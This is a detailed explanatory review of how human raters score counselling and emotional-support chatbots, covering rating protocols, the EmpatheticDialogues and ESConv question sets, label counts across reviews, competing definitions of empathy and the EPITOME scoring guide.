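# Human ratings of counselling chatbots: which qualities are rated, and how their definitions differ

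## How people rate a counselling chatbot

A counselling chatbot is a computer program that holds a written conversation with a person in distress. It may ask what happened, offer comfort or suggest something to try. The newer ones run on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned to write from a very large amount of text. To find out whether one version replies better than another, developers usually ask people to rate them. Crowd workers, students, counsellors or users read a reply or chat with the program, then score it on qualities such as empathy, helpfulness, relevance and fluency.

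Researchers study such replies in two tasks. In empathetic response generation, a program writes a reply that fits the feelings a speaker has expressed. In emotional support conversation, a supporter (a person or a chatbot) explores the problem of a seeker (the person who wants support), comforts the seeker and suggests steps. Each task has one widely copied set of rating questions, and the only label the two sets share is "fluency".

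### Why the judges are people

Automatic marking works when a task has one right answer or a few that look alike, but good counselling replies can look very different from each other. In an invented example, a seeker writes that she failed her driving test again this morning, that the whole office knew she was taking it, and that she can't face them tomorrow. A human supporter answers, "I'm so sorry. Failing twice must sting." A chatbot answers, "That sounds humiliating on top of the disappointment. What are you dreading most about tomorrow?" Many people would prefer the chatbot's reply, even though it shares no words with the human one.

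That matters because the usual automatic scores count shared words. BLEU, which came from machine translation, and ROUGE, which came from text summarisation, compare a program's reply with a reference, the reply that a person gave at the same point. For BLEU-2, a short version common in dialogue papers, the score is

BLEU-2 = b × √(P₁ × P₂)

where P₁ is the share of the reply's words that also occur in the reference, P₂ is the same share for pairs of neighbouring words, and b is a penalty for replies shorter than the reference. The chatbot's question scores 0. Now try a cruel reply: "I'm so sorry. You must be failing at work too." Five of its ten words and two of its nine word pairs occur in the reference, so it scores √(5/10 × 2/9), or 0.33.

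In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) tested how closely automatic scores based on word overlap match human ratings. They asked 25 volunteers from a computer science department to rate replies from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, and excluded two whose ratings agreed poorly with the rest. Some replies came from casual Twitter chat, others from technical help for the Ubuntu operating system. On a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, BLEU-2 reached 0.36 with the human ratings on Twitter and 0.04 on Ubuntu. ROUGE reached 0.12 and 0.05. Two random halves of the volunteers correlated with each other at about 0.95, so the volunteers clearly shared a standard that the automatic scores did not capture.

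In *FEEL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), raters compared the emotional support given by seven chatbots, in pairs, on ten topics. The chatbots' wins and losses gave a human ranking for each topic. Two measures of word overlap, BLEU-2 and ROUGE-2, correlated with the human ranking at −0.08 and −0.33. With only seven chatbots to rank, the minus signs may well be noise, but these results give no evidence that word overlap helps identify which chatbot gives better support.

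BLEU can also favour the wrong kind of program, because it measures how closely replies match the wording of reference replies, not how caring they sound. In *Towards a Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Empathetic Conversational Systems*, Sesagiri Raamkumar and Loh (2024) scored three older systems trained to imitate one collection of conversations. Each got a BLEU of 0.027 on that collection, while GPT-3.5, a general-purpose LLM, got 0.009.

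Other automatic measures do better. In *ER-EDF* (2026), a study of spoken dialogue, scores that compare the meaning of two replies instead of their exact words agreed with human listeners on about 75% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Many researchers now also use an LLM judge, a language model that scores replies in place of a human rater. Zhang and colleagues built one from three LLMs, and its scores correlated with human scores at between 0.33 and 0.51, depending on the quality being rated. Both studies still used human judgements as the standard. Current papers also continue to report the older scores. *EmoStance* (2026) includes BLEU and ROUGE to allow comparison with earlier work, but warns that they cannot stand in for human preference.

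Human ratings are expensive, and *ESC-Judge* (2025) describes raters' agreement on subjective traits as only moderate, so these ratings are not a gold standard.

### What goes into one rating

To interpret an empathy score of 4, a reader needs to know how the study defined empathy, what scale it used, who gave the score, what text that person saw, and whether they were scoring one reply or choosing between two. Together with the label "empathy", these details make up the rating protocol. Each can change the result, as the driving-test case shows. Suppose a second chatbot tells the seeker, "Plenty of good drivers fail more than once. You could tell one friendly colleague first and let the news travel."

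The label here is "empathy", and the definition is the sentence, question or scoring guide that researchers use to tell raters what the word means in that study. If empathy means showing an understanding of the seeker's feelings, the chatbot that asked a question clearly shows more of it, because it named her humiliation. If it means making her feel less alone, the chatbot that gave advice arguably does, because it told her that good drivers fail too. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form on which researchers record the details of such experiments, has a separate block of questions for each quality. One question is whether raters judge the text in its own right or against something outside it. For example, raters can judge the grammar of the advice by itself, but they need the seeker's message to judge its empathy.

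Scales differ in range. Zhang and colleagues score from 0 to 3 and allow decimals, while in *CARE-MH* (2026) an LLM judge scores from 1 to 10. A 3 for the advice could therefore be the top score or a low one. An anchored scale, which has written descriptions for some or all points, leaves less to guesswork. In *EFT-CoT* (2026), which presents a framework for emotion-focused therapy, the lowest point of one scale is labelled "Cold" and covers indifferent, mechanical or judgmental replies. The advice is brisk, but a rater using that guide would be unlikely to give it a 1.

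Ratings also depend on the rater. Only the person seeking help knows whether the advice was comforting, so a crowd worker has to imagine it. A counsellor may care more about whether a question helps explore the problem. *PsyProbe* (2026), on a chatbot for exploratory counselling, divides the ratings accordingly. Users rate coherence, fluency, naturalness, empathy and safety from 1 to 5. The certified counsellor who ran the session rates how well the program understood the core issue and, on a scale from 0 to 2, how good its probing questions were.

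The unit is the text being rated, such as a single reply or a whole dialogue. "What are you dreading most about tomorrow?" is a good reply on its own, but it would be exhausting as the sixth question in a row, and only someone rating the whole dialogue would notice. Sesagiri Raamkumar and Loh recommend separate questions for each unit. They would ask whether the supporter is trying to console the seeker in a single reply, and whether the seeker's distress had eased by the end of the dialogue.

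Ratings also differ in form. In an absolute rating, the rater scores each reply separately, so a reply that asks a question and one that gives advice might both get a 4. In a pairwise comparison, the rater says which of two replies is better, but this doesn't show whether either is good. *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation* (2024) uses both forms. Raters can also compare replies without being given definitions. In *HEART* (2026), human judges chose between two candidate replies in the same support dialogue and explained their choice in their own words, without seeing the study's list of qualities.

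### The EmpatheticDialogues questions

In *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018) introduced EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of about 25,000 short conversations in which one crowd worker describes an emotional situation and another responds. They then tested chatbots in the responder's role. Raters saw a chatbot's output for one example and answered three questions about it.

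For empathy, labelled "Empathy/Sympathy", raters had to say whether the replies showed an understanding of how the person describing the experience felt. The question did not explain the term further. For relevance, they were asked "did the responses seem appropriate to the conversation? Were they on-topic?" For fluency, they were asked "could you understand the responses? Did the language seem accurate?"

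The raters, 221 crowd workers in the United States, answered on a scale from 1 to 5, with 1 labelled "not at all", 3 "somewhat" and 5 "very much". Each rated at least ten examples, every one from a different, randomly chosen model, and each model received at least 100 ratings.

A question that asks about two qualities at once is hard to answer when a reply has only one of them. The cruel reply about failing at work is on-topic but wildly inappropriate, and the protocol gives raters no rule for scoring it. Still, the three questions are short and easy to use and copy, and researchers have copied them often. *Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 146 studies of dialogue systems for mental health, and one of the most cited, from 2020, has exactly these three labels alongside BLEU.

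Some later studies changed what was rated or how the labels were defined. Rashkin and colleagues collected ratings of single outputs, but Sesagiri Raamkumar and Loh report that later studies asked crowd workers the same questions about entire dialogues. *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation* keeps the three labels but broadens the definition of empathy, so that a reply must also convey appropriate emotions of its own.

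### The ESConv questions

ESConv (Emotion Support Conversation), presented in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), is a collection of 1,053 longer dialogues between crowd workers acting as seekers and supporters. Supporters first had to pass a training course, and only 425 of 5,449 applicants did. About three-quarters of the conversations were about a problem the seeker had at the time.

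To test chatbots that had learned from these dialogues, the ESConv team recruited people to chat with two of them in random order and then choose between them. Each pair of chatbots went through 100 conversations. The questions were:

- Fluency: "which bot's responses were more fluent and understandable?"
- Identification, which matches the exploring stage of support: "which bot explored your situation more in depth" and, in the second half of the question, "was more helpful in identifying your problems?"
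- Comforting, the middle stage: "which bot was more skillful in comforting you?"
- Suggestion, which matches the stage of taking action: "which bot gave you more helpful suggestions for your problems?"
- Overall preference: "generally, which bot's emotional support do you prefer?"

The list does not include "empathy" or "relevance". In the same study, seekers rated human supporters on both qualities while the team was collecting the dialogues, and those ratings are easy to confuse with the comparison of chatbots.

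| Occasion | Who was under judgement | What the rater answered |
|---|---|---|
| During data collection, after every two supporter messages | The human supporter | "Do those messages help you feel better?", from one to five stars, recorded as helpfulness |
| After the same chat | The seeker's own state and the human supporter | Three 1–5 ratings: intensity of the seeker's emotion, the supporter's empathy and understanding, relevance of the replies to the topic |
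| Later test of chatbots | Two chatbots, against each other | The five comparison questions |

The team used the survey after each chat to screen conversations for the collection. A supporter needed, for example, at least 3 for understanding and 4 for relevance, but could miss one criterion and still pass. Emotion intensity measures how strongly the seeker felt before and after the chat, rather than the supporter's performance. On average it fell from 4.04 to 2.14. The team rechecked 130 conversations in which the seeker's emotion had apparently not improved although the other criteria looked fine, and corrected 92% of them. Most often the seeker had read the scale backwards and used a high number to mean feeling good.

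The comparison questions also stayed in use after the set-up changed. *FADO* (2022) repeats all five almost word for word, but its three annotators read pairs of replies to 150 test examples instead of chatting with the bots, and chose the better reply by majority vote. They therefore judged which bot "is more skillful in comforting you" without having been upset themselves. Their answers may still be useful as outsiders' guesses about what would comfort a seeker, but should not be treated as seekers' reports.

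### One label for two things, two labels for one

Psychologists use the term "jingle fallacy" for assuming that two measures capture the same thing because they share a name, and "jangle fallacy" for assuming that they capture different things because their names differ. In chatbot ratings, these are the same-label problem and the different-label problem. Both come from relying on a rating's label to identify its construct, meaning the property the rating is supposed to capture.

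Studies also use "relevance" to mean different things. Rashkin and colleagues asked whether replies seemed appropriate and on-topic. In *MindTailor* (2026), participants described a current concern and rated replies to it, and relevance meant how far a reply resonated with them and fitted their situation. Advising the woman who failed her driving test to tell one friendly colleague is on-topic, but it does not fit her situation if she has no friendly colleague. Raters could give that reply a 5 under the first definition and a 2 under the second. *MindTailor* cites the ESConv study as its source for this quality, but ESConv's own relevance rating, in the seeker survey, concerned the topic of the conversation.

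Studies can also use different labels for very similar qualities. In *FEEL*, Zhang and colleagues define "comprehensibility" as the extent to which the supporter understands the seeker's experiences and feelings, which is very close to what Rashkin and colleagues call empathy. Anyone who sorted studies by label would probably group it with fluency instead, next to "could you understand the responses?"

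Papers may use different names for the same quality, and only the definitions show when they do. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020), a survey of dialogue research in general, found 21 names for qualities, 11 of which appeared in only one paper. Comparing the definitions and the instructions given to raters showed that several of the 21 names referred to the same quality as another name.

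## Which qualities studies choose, and how often

In the fullest available count of human ratings for emotional support chatbots, fluency is the most common label and empathy is second. Helpfulness barely appears, which is odd because these programs are meant to help. The ranking depends a good deal on which papers are counted, and it also changes if labels with nearly the same meaning are grouped.

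### A count of 18 papers

The count comes from the tables of Lee and colleagues, whose review covers 146 studies from 2020 to May 2024. They list the measures for only 27 of these studies: the ten most cited papers on older systems built for one task, eight papers that use ESConv, and ten that use LLMs. The groups add up to 28 because the original ESConv paper is in two of them. Nine of the 27 papers have no human-rated quality in the tables, and the other 18 have three or four labels each.

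| Label | All 18 papers | The 8 ESConv papers | The other 10 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 13 | 8 | 5 |
| Empathy | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Identification | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Suggestion | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Relevance | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Comforting | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Coherence | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Helpfulness | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Naturalness | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Informativeness | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Another 12 labels appear once each, including rapport, safety, veracity and willingness to reply. In total, the 18 papers use 22 labels, 13 of which appear in only one paper each.

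These figures come from Lee and colleagues' tables that describe the papers one by one. Their summary table, which is arranged by measure, omits nine uses: all four ESConv labels in the original ESConv paper, empathy in a 2021 paper by Kim and colleagues, and four labels that it leaves out altogether (grammar correctness, willingness to reply, emotional support and knowledge). Their running text includes one extra paper for suggestion and one for empathy. If the text is right, suggestion rises to seven and empathy to ten, and the top two places stay the same. The figures exclude ESConv's question about overall preference because none of the tables includes it.

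People may have rated a chatbot even if its cell is empty. Lee and colleagues show no human ratings for a Chinese question-answering system by Lai and colleagues. In another review, *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling*, Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026) list six raters and four labels (helpfulness, fluency, relevance and logic) for what appears to be the same system. Adding these labels to the counts would bring fluency to 14, relevance to six and helpfulness to three.

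The bigger problem is that the sample is far from random. It favours highly cited papers, which other researchers imitate, and Lee and colleagues picked eight papers because they used ESConv. Those eight account for every use of suggestion and comforting, and for six of the seven uses of identification. In the other ten papers, empathy is the most common quality with seven uses, and fluency and relevance have five each. The review also excluded studies of user experience and clinical effectiveness, where researchers are more likely to ask about satisfaction or mood. The table therefore shows fairly well what well-known technical papers measured up to early 2024, but it can't be used to estimate what share of all counselling studies rate empathy.

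### How copying shapes the count

Half of the 18 papers use one of two sets of labels for the qualities rated. Four use the EmpatheticDialogues set (empathy, relevance and fluency), and the chatbots in all four were trained on that dataset. Five of the eight ESConv papers use the other set (fluency, identification, comforting and suggestion).

The reason is probably practical. A team that trains a new chatbot on ESConv wants to show that it beats earlier chatbots trained on ESConv. Reusing the list of questions from the earlier papers saves the team from designing and defending a new one, and it makes the results look comparable. Later teams then have another paper to take the list from. The choice of training data can therefore settle the choice of labels before anyone has asked which qualities matter for this particular chatbot.

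Each copy of a set adds one to the count for every label in it. Fluency gains the most because it is in both sets, which account for nine of its 13 uses. All five uses of comforting come from the ESConv set.

One way to remove the effect of copying is to count each distinct set once, however many papers use it. The 18 papers use 11 distinct sets. Fluency and empathy tie at six sets each, coherence rises to third with four, identification has three, and comforting drops to one. Researchers have therefore added coherence to their sets on several separate occasions. Comforting looks popular mainly because the one set that includes it was widely used.

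Copying is common but not universal, even among the eight ESConv papers. Zhao and colleagues replaced comforting with empathy. Tu and colleagues kept only fluency and added empathy and knowledge. Zhou and colleagues also kept only fluency, but added informativeness, coherence and supportiveness. A paper can also copy a label but change the protocol, as FADO did when it switched from chatting to reading.

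### How far the sets overlap

A simple measure of overlap between two studies is

overlap = number of labels that both studies use ÷ number of labels that at least one of them uses

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two sets of labels by dividing the number they share by the number of different labels in total. It ranges from 0, when the sets have nothing in common, to 1, when they are identical. The EmpatheticDialogues set has three labels and the ESConv set has four. Only fluency is in both, so there are six different labels and the index is 1/6, or 0.17. Including ESConv's overall preference question would make it 1/7.

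The 18 papers form 153 pairs, and their average overlap is 0.25. Very different cases go into that average:

| What the two papers have in common | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Every label | 16 |
| Some labels, including at least one besides fluency | 50 |
| Fluency only | 36 |
| Nothing | 51 |

Of the 153 pairs of papers, 16 use identical labels, and all 16 come from the two copied sets. Another 87 pairs share no label or only fluency, so for more than half of the pairs, readers can compare at most how well the chatbots write, not how well they support people. Both papers rate empathy in 36 pairs.

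There is little agreement on what to rate once copied sets of qualities are excluded. If each of the 11 distinct sets counts once, the average overlap falls to 0.14. The average is 0.54 among the eight ESConv papers, but 0.13 among the five LLM papers with human ratings, no two of which use the same set. Perhaps teams that start from a general-purpose model feel less bound to the questions that came with a particular dialogue dataset, but five papers with rather different tasks are too few to establish a trend.

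The index compares only labels, so it can be too low when studies use different labels for the same quality and too high when they use the same label with different definitions.

### Counting constructs instead of labels

The different-label problem can greatly distort a count of how many papers rate helpfulness. Only two of the 18 papers use that label, which Lee and colleagues describe as the usefulness of a reply to the user's needs. They describe suggestion as offering useful advice, comforting as providing comfort effectively, and supportiveness as shifting the user's emotions in a positive direction. The woman who failed her driving test would probably call a reply that did any of these helpful.

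The next table groups labels by these descriptions, or by the label alone where there is no description. Each paper counts once per group, even if it uses several of the group's labels.

| Construct | Labels in the group | Papers, of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-written language | Fluency, naturalness, grammar correctness | 16 |
| Help | Helpfulness, suggestion, comforting, supportiveness, emotional support | 10 |
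| Empathy | Empathy | 9 |
| Fit with the conversation | Relevance, coherence | 9 |
| Grasp of the problem | Identification | 7 |

When papers are grouped by the quality they rate rather than the label they use, the number rating help increases from two to ten, more than the number rating empathy. Fit with the conversation, previously split between two labels, is now rated in as many papers as empathy.

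Comforting could reasonably be grouped with empathy instead of help, since Lee and colleagues describe empathy in terms of warmth and concern. That would raise the count for empathy from nine papers to 14. The count for help would stay at ten, because every paper that rates comforting also rates suggestion, which would still count as help.

This kind of grouping is also only partly reliable, because Lee and colleagues give one short description for most labels and apply it to every paper that uses the label. Raters in those studies may have been given different definitions. A proper count by construct would need the original definitions from all 18 papers.

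### Counts from other mental health reviews

Cho and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of LLM-based counselling chatbots, found in a May 2025 search. Only one of these, Lai's system, appears to be among the 27 papers above, so the review is a nearly separate check. Eighteen of the 20 studies had some human evaluation, but this did not always mean rating replies. In one study, for example, people only removed low-quality data.

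Seven studies in this sample rate empathy, more than any other quality. Five rate fluency, four each rate helpfulness, relevance and professionalism, and three each rate coherence and usefulness. These figures depend on how strictly one counts. Relevance rises to six if one includes a study that rated "relevancy" and another that rated "emotional relevance" and "contextual relevance". Fluency also rises to six if one includes a study that collected comments on it instead of scores.

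Here too, helpfulness is more common when counted as a construct than as a label. Seven studies use either "helpfulness" or "usefulness", and none uses both, so the construct is as common as empathy. Professionalism, which none of Lee and colleagues' 18 papers rated, is as common as helpfulness. This may be because counsellors and other experts did some of the rating, or because these chatbots are more often meant to sound like a trained counsellor.

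There may be a third family of copied labels. Three of the 20 studies used PsyQA, a Chinese collection of mental health questions and answers. All three had six raters and rated both helpfulness and relevance, a pair of labels that only one other study in the review used. The copying is a guess, because Cho and colleagues don't report where the rating questions came from, but it fits the pattern around EmpatheticDialogues and ESConv.

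Studies of users measure different things from studies of replies. Gong, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text-based Conversational Agents for Mental Health*, reviewed 132 studies from a search in May and June 2024. The participants were mostly users describing their own state or their experience of the chatbot, rather than judges scoring its replies. Of the 132 studies, 126 used questionnaires or standardised scales, and 43 used interviews.

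Gong and colleagues cite 45 works on reductions in depression, anxiety, stress and similar states, 27 on ease of use and 26 on satisfaction. They cite only five on emotional intelligence, the category closest to empathy, and nine on how users saw the chatbot's performance, which includes fluency and informativeness. These citations are examples, not a full count, so the true numbers may be higher. Even so, the gap is wide enough to show that fluency and empathy ratings are a minor part of this literature.

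Computer science and medicine already evaluated mental health chatbots differently before LLM chatbots. *An Integrative Survey on Mental Health Conversational Agents* (Cho, Rai and colleagues, 2023) compared papers from the two fields published between 2017 and 2022. Six papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, built or tested a chatbot, and all six assessed only the quality of the dialogue, such as its fluency or friendliness. Of 43 medical papers, 40 measured outcomes in people, often with clinical questionnaires for depression or anxiety.

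*Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (Arnaout, Goel and colleagues, 2026) examined 135 papers on mental health from the ACL Anthology and found that just over half had no human evaluation (52% in its table, 54% in its text). The search was done in November 2025, and 36% of the papers were from that year.

The 135 papers include systems that detect depression in social media posts or summarise therapy sessions, and a detection system produces no reply to rate, so the review doesn't show that half of all counselling chatbots go unrated. The review also defines its 29% figure on expertise in two ways. In the table, it is the share of all papers that had human evaluation but no mental health experts, which is about 39 papers. In the text, it is the share of papers with human evaluation that had no such experts, which is about 19. Arnaout and colleagues don't count individual labels,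 so their review can't be used to check the ranking of fluency and empathy.

### Comparison with text generation in general

Some of these choices have little to do with counselling. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) studied how researchers evaluate natural language generation, which covers translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks where a program writes text. They used LLMs to extract details from 14,171 conference papers published between 2020 and 2025, and kept 3,334 on text generation.

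The qualities most often rated in human evaluations were fluency (806 papers) and relevance to the input (805), followed by factual truth (778), correctness (694) and coherence (630). Informativeness was ninth (391).

Empathy is far down the list. It wasn't among the 111 qualities in the classification that Yang and colleagues started from, so they added a category for it. Papers used that category 108 times, counting both human raters and LLM judges. Counselling researchers therefore seem to have adopted fluency and relevance from the field's general practice, while empathy distinguishes work on emotional support.

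These counts have the same weakness as the others, on a much larger scale. Yang and colleagues used an LLM to sort 7,418 differently worded labels, and gave it only the names. Two people checked a sample of the results and gave average marks of 4.45 and 4.81 out of 5, so the sorting usually made sense as a reading of the names. But the names alone don't show whether two papers meant the same thing by "relevance".

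Trends over time may matter more for counselling than the totals. Dialogue papers now use human ratings of fluency and informativeness much less often than they did, probably because LLMs write so well that these ratings no longer separate good systems from bad ones. If so, fluency was the most commonly rated quality in Lee and colleagues' 18 papers partly because chatbots could still produce garbled sentences at the time.

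LLM judges are also changing which labels are common. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of the text generation papers used an LLM judge. By 2025 the share was 46%, while the share with human evaluation had fallen from 51% in 2020 to 43%. The most commonly rated qualities differ between the two methods. Fluency ranks first in human evaluations but isn't in the top ten for LLM judges. Usefulness, usually labelled "helpfulness", ranks seventh for LLM judges and isn't in the human top ten. Helpfulness may therefore become a more common label in counselling papers even if no more people are asked to rate it.

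### Papers from 2025 and 2026

None of these reviews counts labels in counselling papers from 2026, and they cover few papers from 2025. Only two of the 20 studies that Cho and colleagues reviewed are from 2025. One of them asked users about 11 qualities, including active listening, appropriate questions and personalisation. That is nearly three times as many qualities as in any of the 18 older papers.

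Individual papers still use the old sets of qualities, with changes. In *PRCCF* (2026), crowd workers talk to two models about the same scenario and compare them on identification, comforting, suggestion and overall preference. These are the ESConv questions without fluency, which fits the decline Yang and colleagues found.

*Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) keeps fluency and uses "comfort" for single replies, then adds four labels for whole dialogues. One of the four, advice timing, covers whether suggestions come only after the supporter has understood the seeker and offered enough emotional support. A rater could give "You could tell one friendly colleague first" a low score for timing if the chatbot hadn't yet asked what the seeker was dreading. None of the 22 labels in the older papers deals specifically with timing.

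Other recent papers use different lists of qualities. *EFT-CoT* includes empathy, helpfulness and professionalism in its general measures of counselling quality, a combination also found among the studies Cho and colleagues reviewed. *FiSMiness* (2025) takes its initial criteria for human evaluation from Kang and colleagues. One criterion, "emotion", concerns the emotional intensity of a reply and how it could affect the seeker's state.

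A newer set shows signs of spreading. *EmoHarbor* (2026), which evaluates chatbots by simulating what goes on in a user's mind, has five-point scoring guides for qualities such as human-likeness, engagement, empathy and mood improvement. Four months later, *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026) used ten general measures that it credits to Ye and colleagues. Its descriptions of human-likeness closely follow those in *EmoHarbor*, and both give high scores for a natural and friendly tone, so *EmoHarbor* is probably the source. One reuse is weak evidence of a new standard, but the EmpatheticDialogues and ESConv questions must also have spread from a first reuse.

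## Empathy

Researchers who build counselling chatbots have defined empathy for raters in at least four ways: understanding a person's feelings, imagining their situation, cheering them up, or showing them warmth. A reply can do one of these well and another badly, so some researchers split empathy into parts and score each one. Others keep a single score, an approach that has some support from research on psychotherapy.

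### Four definitions for raters

Rashkin and colleagues asked whether replies in EmpatheticDialogues showed an understanding of the speaker's feelings. *EmpHi* (Chen, Li and Yang, 2022) used a more demanding definition. Its raters judged whether the listener understands and shares the feeling, and also considered the question "Can the listener imagine what it would be like in the speaker's situation?"

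*Emily* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2021) describes a chatbot meant to turn negative moods into positive ones. Its definition of empathy accordingly covers whether the system perceives the user's emotional state and then brings out positive emotions. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) presents MentalBench, a collection of 10,000 counselling messages, each with one human reply and nine LLM replies. The paper defines empathy as the emotional warmth, validation (telling people that their feelings make sense) and concern in a reply.

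Suppose a chatbot tells the woman who failed her driving test, "So tomorrow you'll walk in and everyone will ask how it went. You must be dreading having to say it out loud." The reply stays close to her story and describes what she might face the next morning, but it offers no comfort. The table shows the scores a rater might give by applying each definition strictly.

| Definition | What earns a high score | Plausible score, 1 to 5 |
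|---|---|---|
| EmpatheticDialogues | Showing an understanding of the speaker's feelings | 5 |
| EmpHi | Understanding and sharing the feeling, imagining the situation | 4 |
| MentalBench | Warmth, validation and concern | 2 or 3 |
| Emily | Perceiving the emotion, then bringing out a positive one | 1 or 2 |

MentalBench defines empathy in terms of warmth, but its scoring guide gives a 3 for "some signs of emotional understanding", so it is unclear which of the two the score measures.

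The definition of empathy can determine whether a study finds any difference between replies. MentalBench has a separate score for understanding, meaning how accurately a reply reflects the user's emotional experience, which is close to what Rashkin and colleagues call empathy. Badawi and colleagues print the ratings for one conversation as an example. All ten replies got a human score of 5 for understanding, but for empathy seven got a 3, two got a 4 and one got a 5. Under Rashkin and colleagues' definition, all ten would probably have tied for the top empathy score. One conversation can't show how often this happens.

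Some evidence also suggests that the wording matters less than this. Three of the four studies had people rate human-written replies from EmpatheticDialogues, and the average empathy scores were almost the same: 4.19 for Rashkin and colleagues, 4.04 for Chen and colleagues and 4.05 for Wang and colleagues. Perhaps raters skim the definition and go by their own idea of empathy, or perhaps ordinary human replies do fairly well on all three definitions. The averages are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because each study used its own raters and sample of replies, and the Emily study had only one rater. A proper test would give the same replies to similar groups of raters and change only the definition.

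The studies also disagree about whether empathy and sympathy are distinct. Rashkin and colleagues labelled their question "Empathy/Sympathy", while Chen and colleagues say that the two differ. They found that MIME, an earlier chatbot, usually answered sad messages with "I am sorry to hear that", whereas people often asked a question or acknowledged the feeling.

### Emotional, cognitive and behavioural empathy

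Psychologists commonly divide empathy into feeling and understanding. Emotional, or affective, empathy is an emotional response to what another person feels, such as becoming sad because a friend is sad. Cognitive empathy is working out what the other person feels, without necessarily feeling it too. Behavioural empathy is what someone says or does to convey either of these.

Experts differ on how much weight to give feeling and understanding in defining empathy. In *Measuring perceived empathy in dialogue systems*, Concannon and Tomalin (2023) quote a definition by Batson and co-authors that lists feelings, including compassion, tenderness and grief. They contrast it with one by Hojat, who describes empathy as mainly cognitive: understanding a patient's experiences, being able to communicate that understanding, and intending to help. A doctor who understands what a patient is afraid of,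 says so, and intends to help could meet Hojat's definition without feeling any of the emotions on Batson's list.

The definitions given to chatbot raters also differ in the type of empathy they cover. EmpatheticDialogues has raters look for signs of cognitive empathy, MentalBench mostly for signs of emotional empathy, and EmpHi for both. Emily's definition adds an effect on the user, which is closer to what other studies call comforting or helpfulness.

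Raters see only the words of a chat, so all of these are ratings of behaviour. Concannon and Tomalin call this perceived empathy and distinguish it from inherent empathy, the capacity itself. Careless wording can confuse the two. They discuss a study by Zhu and colleagues in which raters judged whether the speaker "understands the feelings of others". A rater who believes no computer program understands anything could give every reply a 1. Asking whether the reply shows understanding would mostly avoid this problem, because raters can answer without deciding what goes on inside the program.

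### How EPITOME scores three parts of empathy

Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, developed a scoring guide called EPITOME with clinical psychologists. They designed it for online peer support, where people without training answer one another's posts. It has one emotional part and two cognitive ones:

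- **Emotional reactions** express warmth, compassion or concern that the supporter felt on reading the post.
- **Interpretations** communicate an understanding of feelings and experiences that the supporter has inferred from the post.
- **Explorations** ask about feelings and experiences that the post leaves out.

Each part is scored 0 if absent, 1 if weak and 2 if strong. The examples below are all replies to the post "I am about to have an anxiety attack."

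| Part | Weak (1) | Strong (2) | What makes it strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" | It names the supporter's emotion |
| Interpretations | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" | It names the inferred feeling, or describes a similar experience |
| Explorations | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" | It asks about a specific feeling |

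Replies that only give advice (such as "Try talking to friends") or facts get 0 on all three parts, as do abusive replies.

In the driving-test example, the reply "That sounds humiliating on top of the disappointment. What are you dreading most about tomorrow?" would probably score 0 for emotional reactions, 2 for interpretations and 2 for explorations. "I'm so sorry. Failing twice must sting" might score 2, 2 and 0. The totals are the same, although the first reply invites her to say more and the second expresses concern. The advice to tell one friendly colleague would score 0 on all three, even if it made the next day bearable. The scale is therefore reasonable as a measure of empathy, but not as a measure of how much a reply helps.

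Scoring empathy takes practice, so Sharma and colleagues trained eight crowd workers through phone calls and feedback on 50 to 100 sample posts each. The workers then scored 10,143 replies from the support network TalkLife and from mental health forums on Reddit. They judged one part of empathy at a time and highlighted the words that justified each score.

| Part | Absent | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
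| Emotional reactions | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Interpretations | 71% | 3% | 26% |
| Explorations | 76% | 9% | 15% |

Peer supporters often hinted at concern but rarely named what they felt. When they showed any understanding of the other person's feeling, they usually named it or described a similar experience. The weak level of the interpretations scale therefore adds little, and in practice the scale is close to a yes-or-no question.

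### What a single score missed in earlier chatbots

In *A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems*, Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2024) surveyed 21 systems and criticised the usual reliance on a single empathy score. They write that every system had a human study, but their table lists none for two of them. The typical study combined the three EmpatheticDialogues ratings with a pairwise comparison.

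They object that a single score hides what a system is good at. One chatbot might express concern well while another shows more understanding, and both could average 3.5. They also object to how researchers sample replies. A program could answer every happy message with "I'm happy to hear that" and every sad one with "I'm sorry to hear that". If each rater sees only one exchange, the program looks empathetic, relevant and fluent every time, and nobody notices that it has just two replies.

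To look for such problems, Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues ran nine of the systems, all trained on EmpatheticDialogues, on the 2,547 conversations in its test set. At each turn, a system was given the human conversation up to that point and wrote the next reply. Every system therefore received the same 5,255 prompts, but none had to continue a conversation that included its own earlier replies. The team then measured four things automatically.

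**Specificity** is about whether a reply deals with particular experiences or stays general. The team estimated it from how rare the words are. For each word,

rarity = log(R ÷ c)

where R is the number of text samples in the dataset and c is the number that contain the word. They rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1 and averaged it over the reply. "Humiliating" would score higher than "sorry". All nine systems were less specific than people, and four were less specific than the original EmpatheticDialogues system.

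**Reflection** means saying back to people what they have expressed, ideally with some added understanding. The team measured it with PAIR, a model trained to score this skill in counselling. All but one of the systems scored lower than humans, whose own scores were also low.

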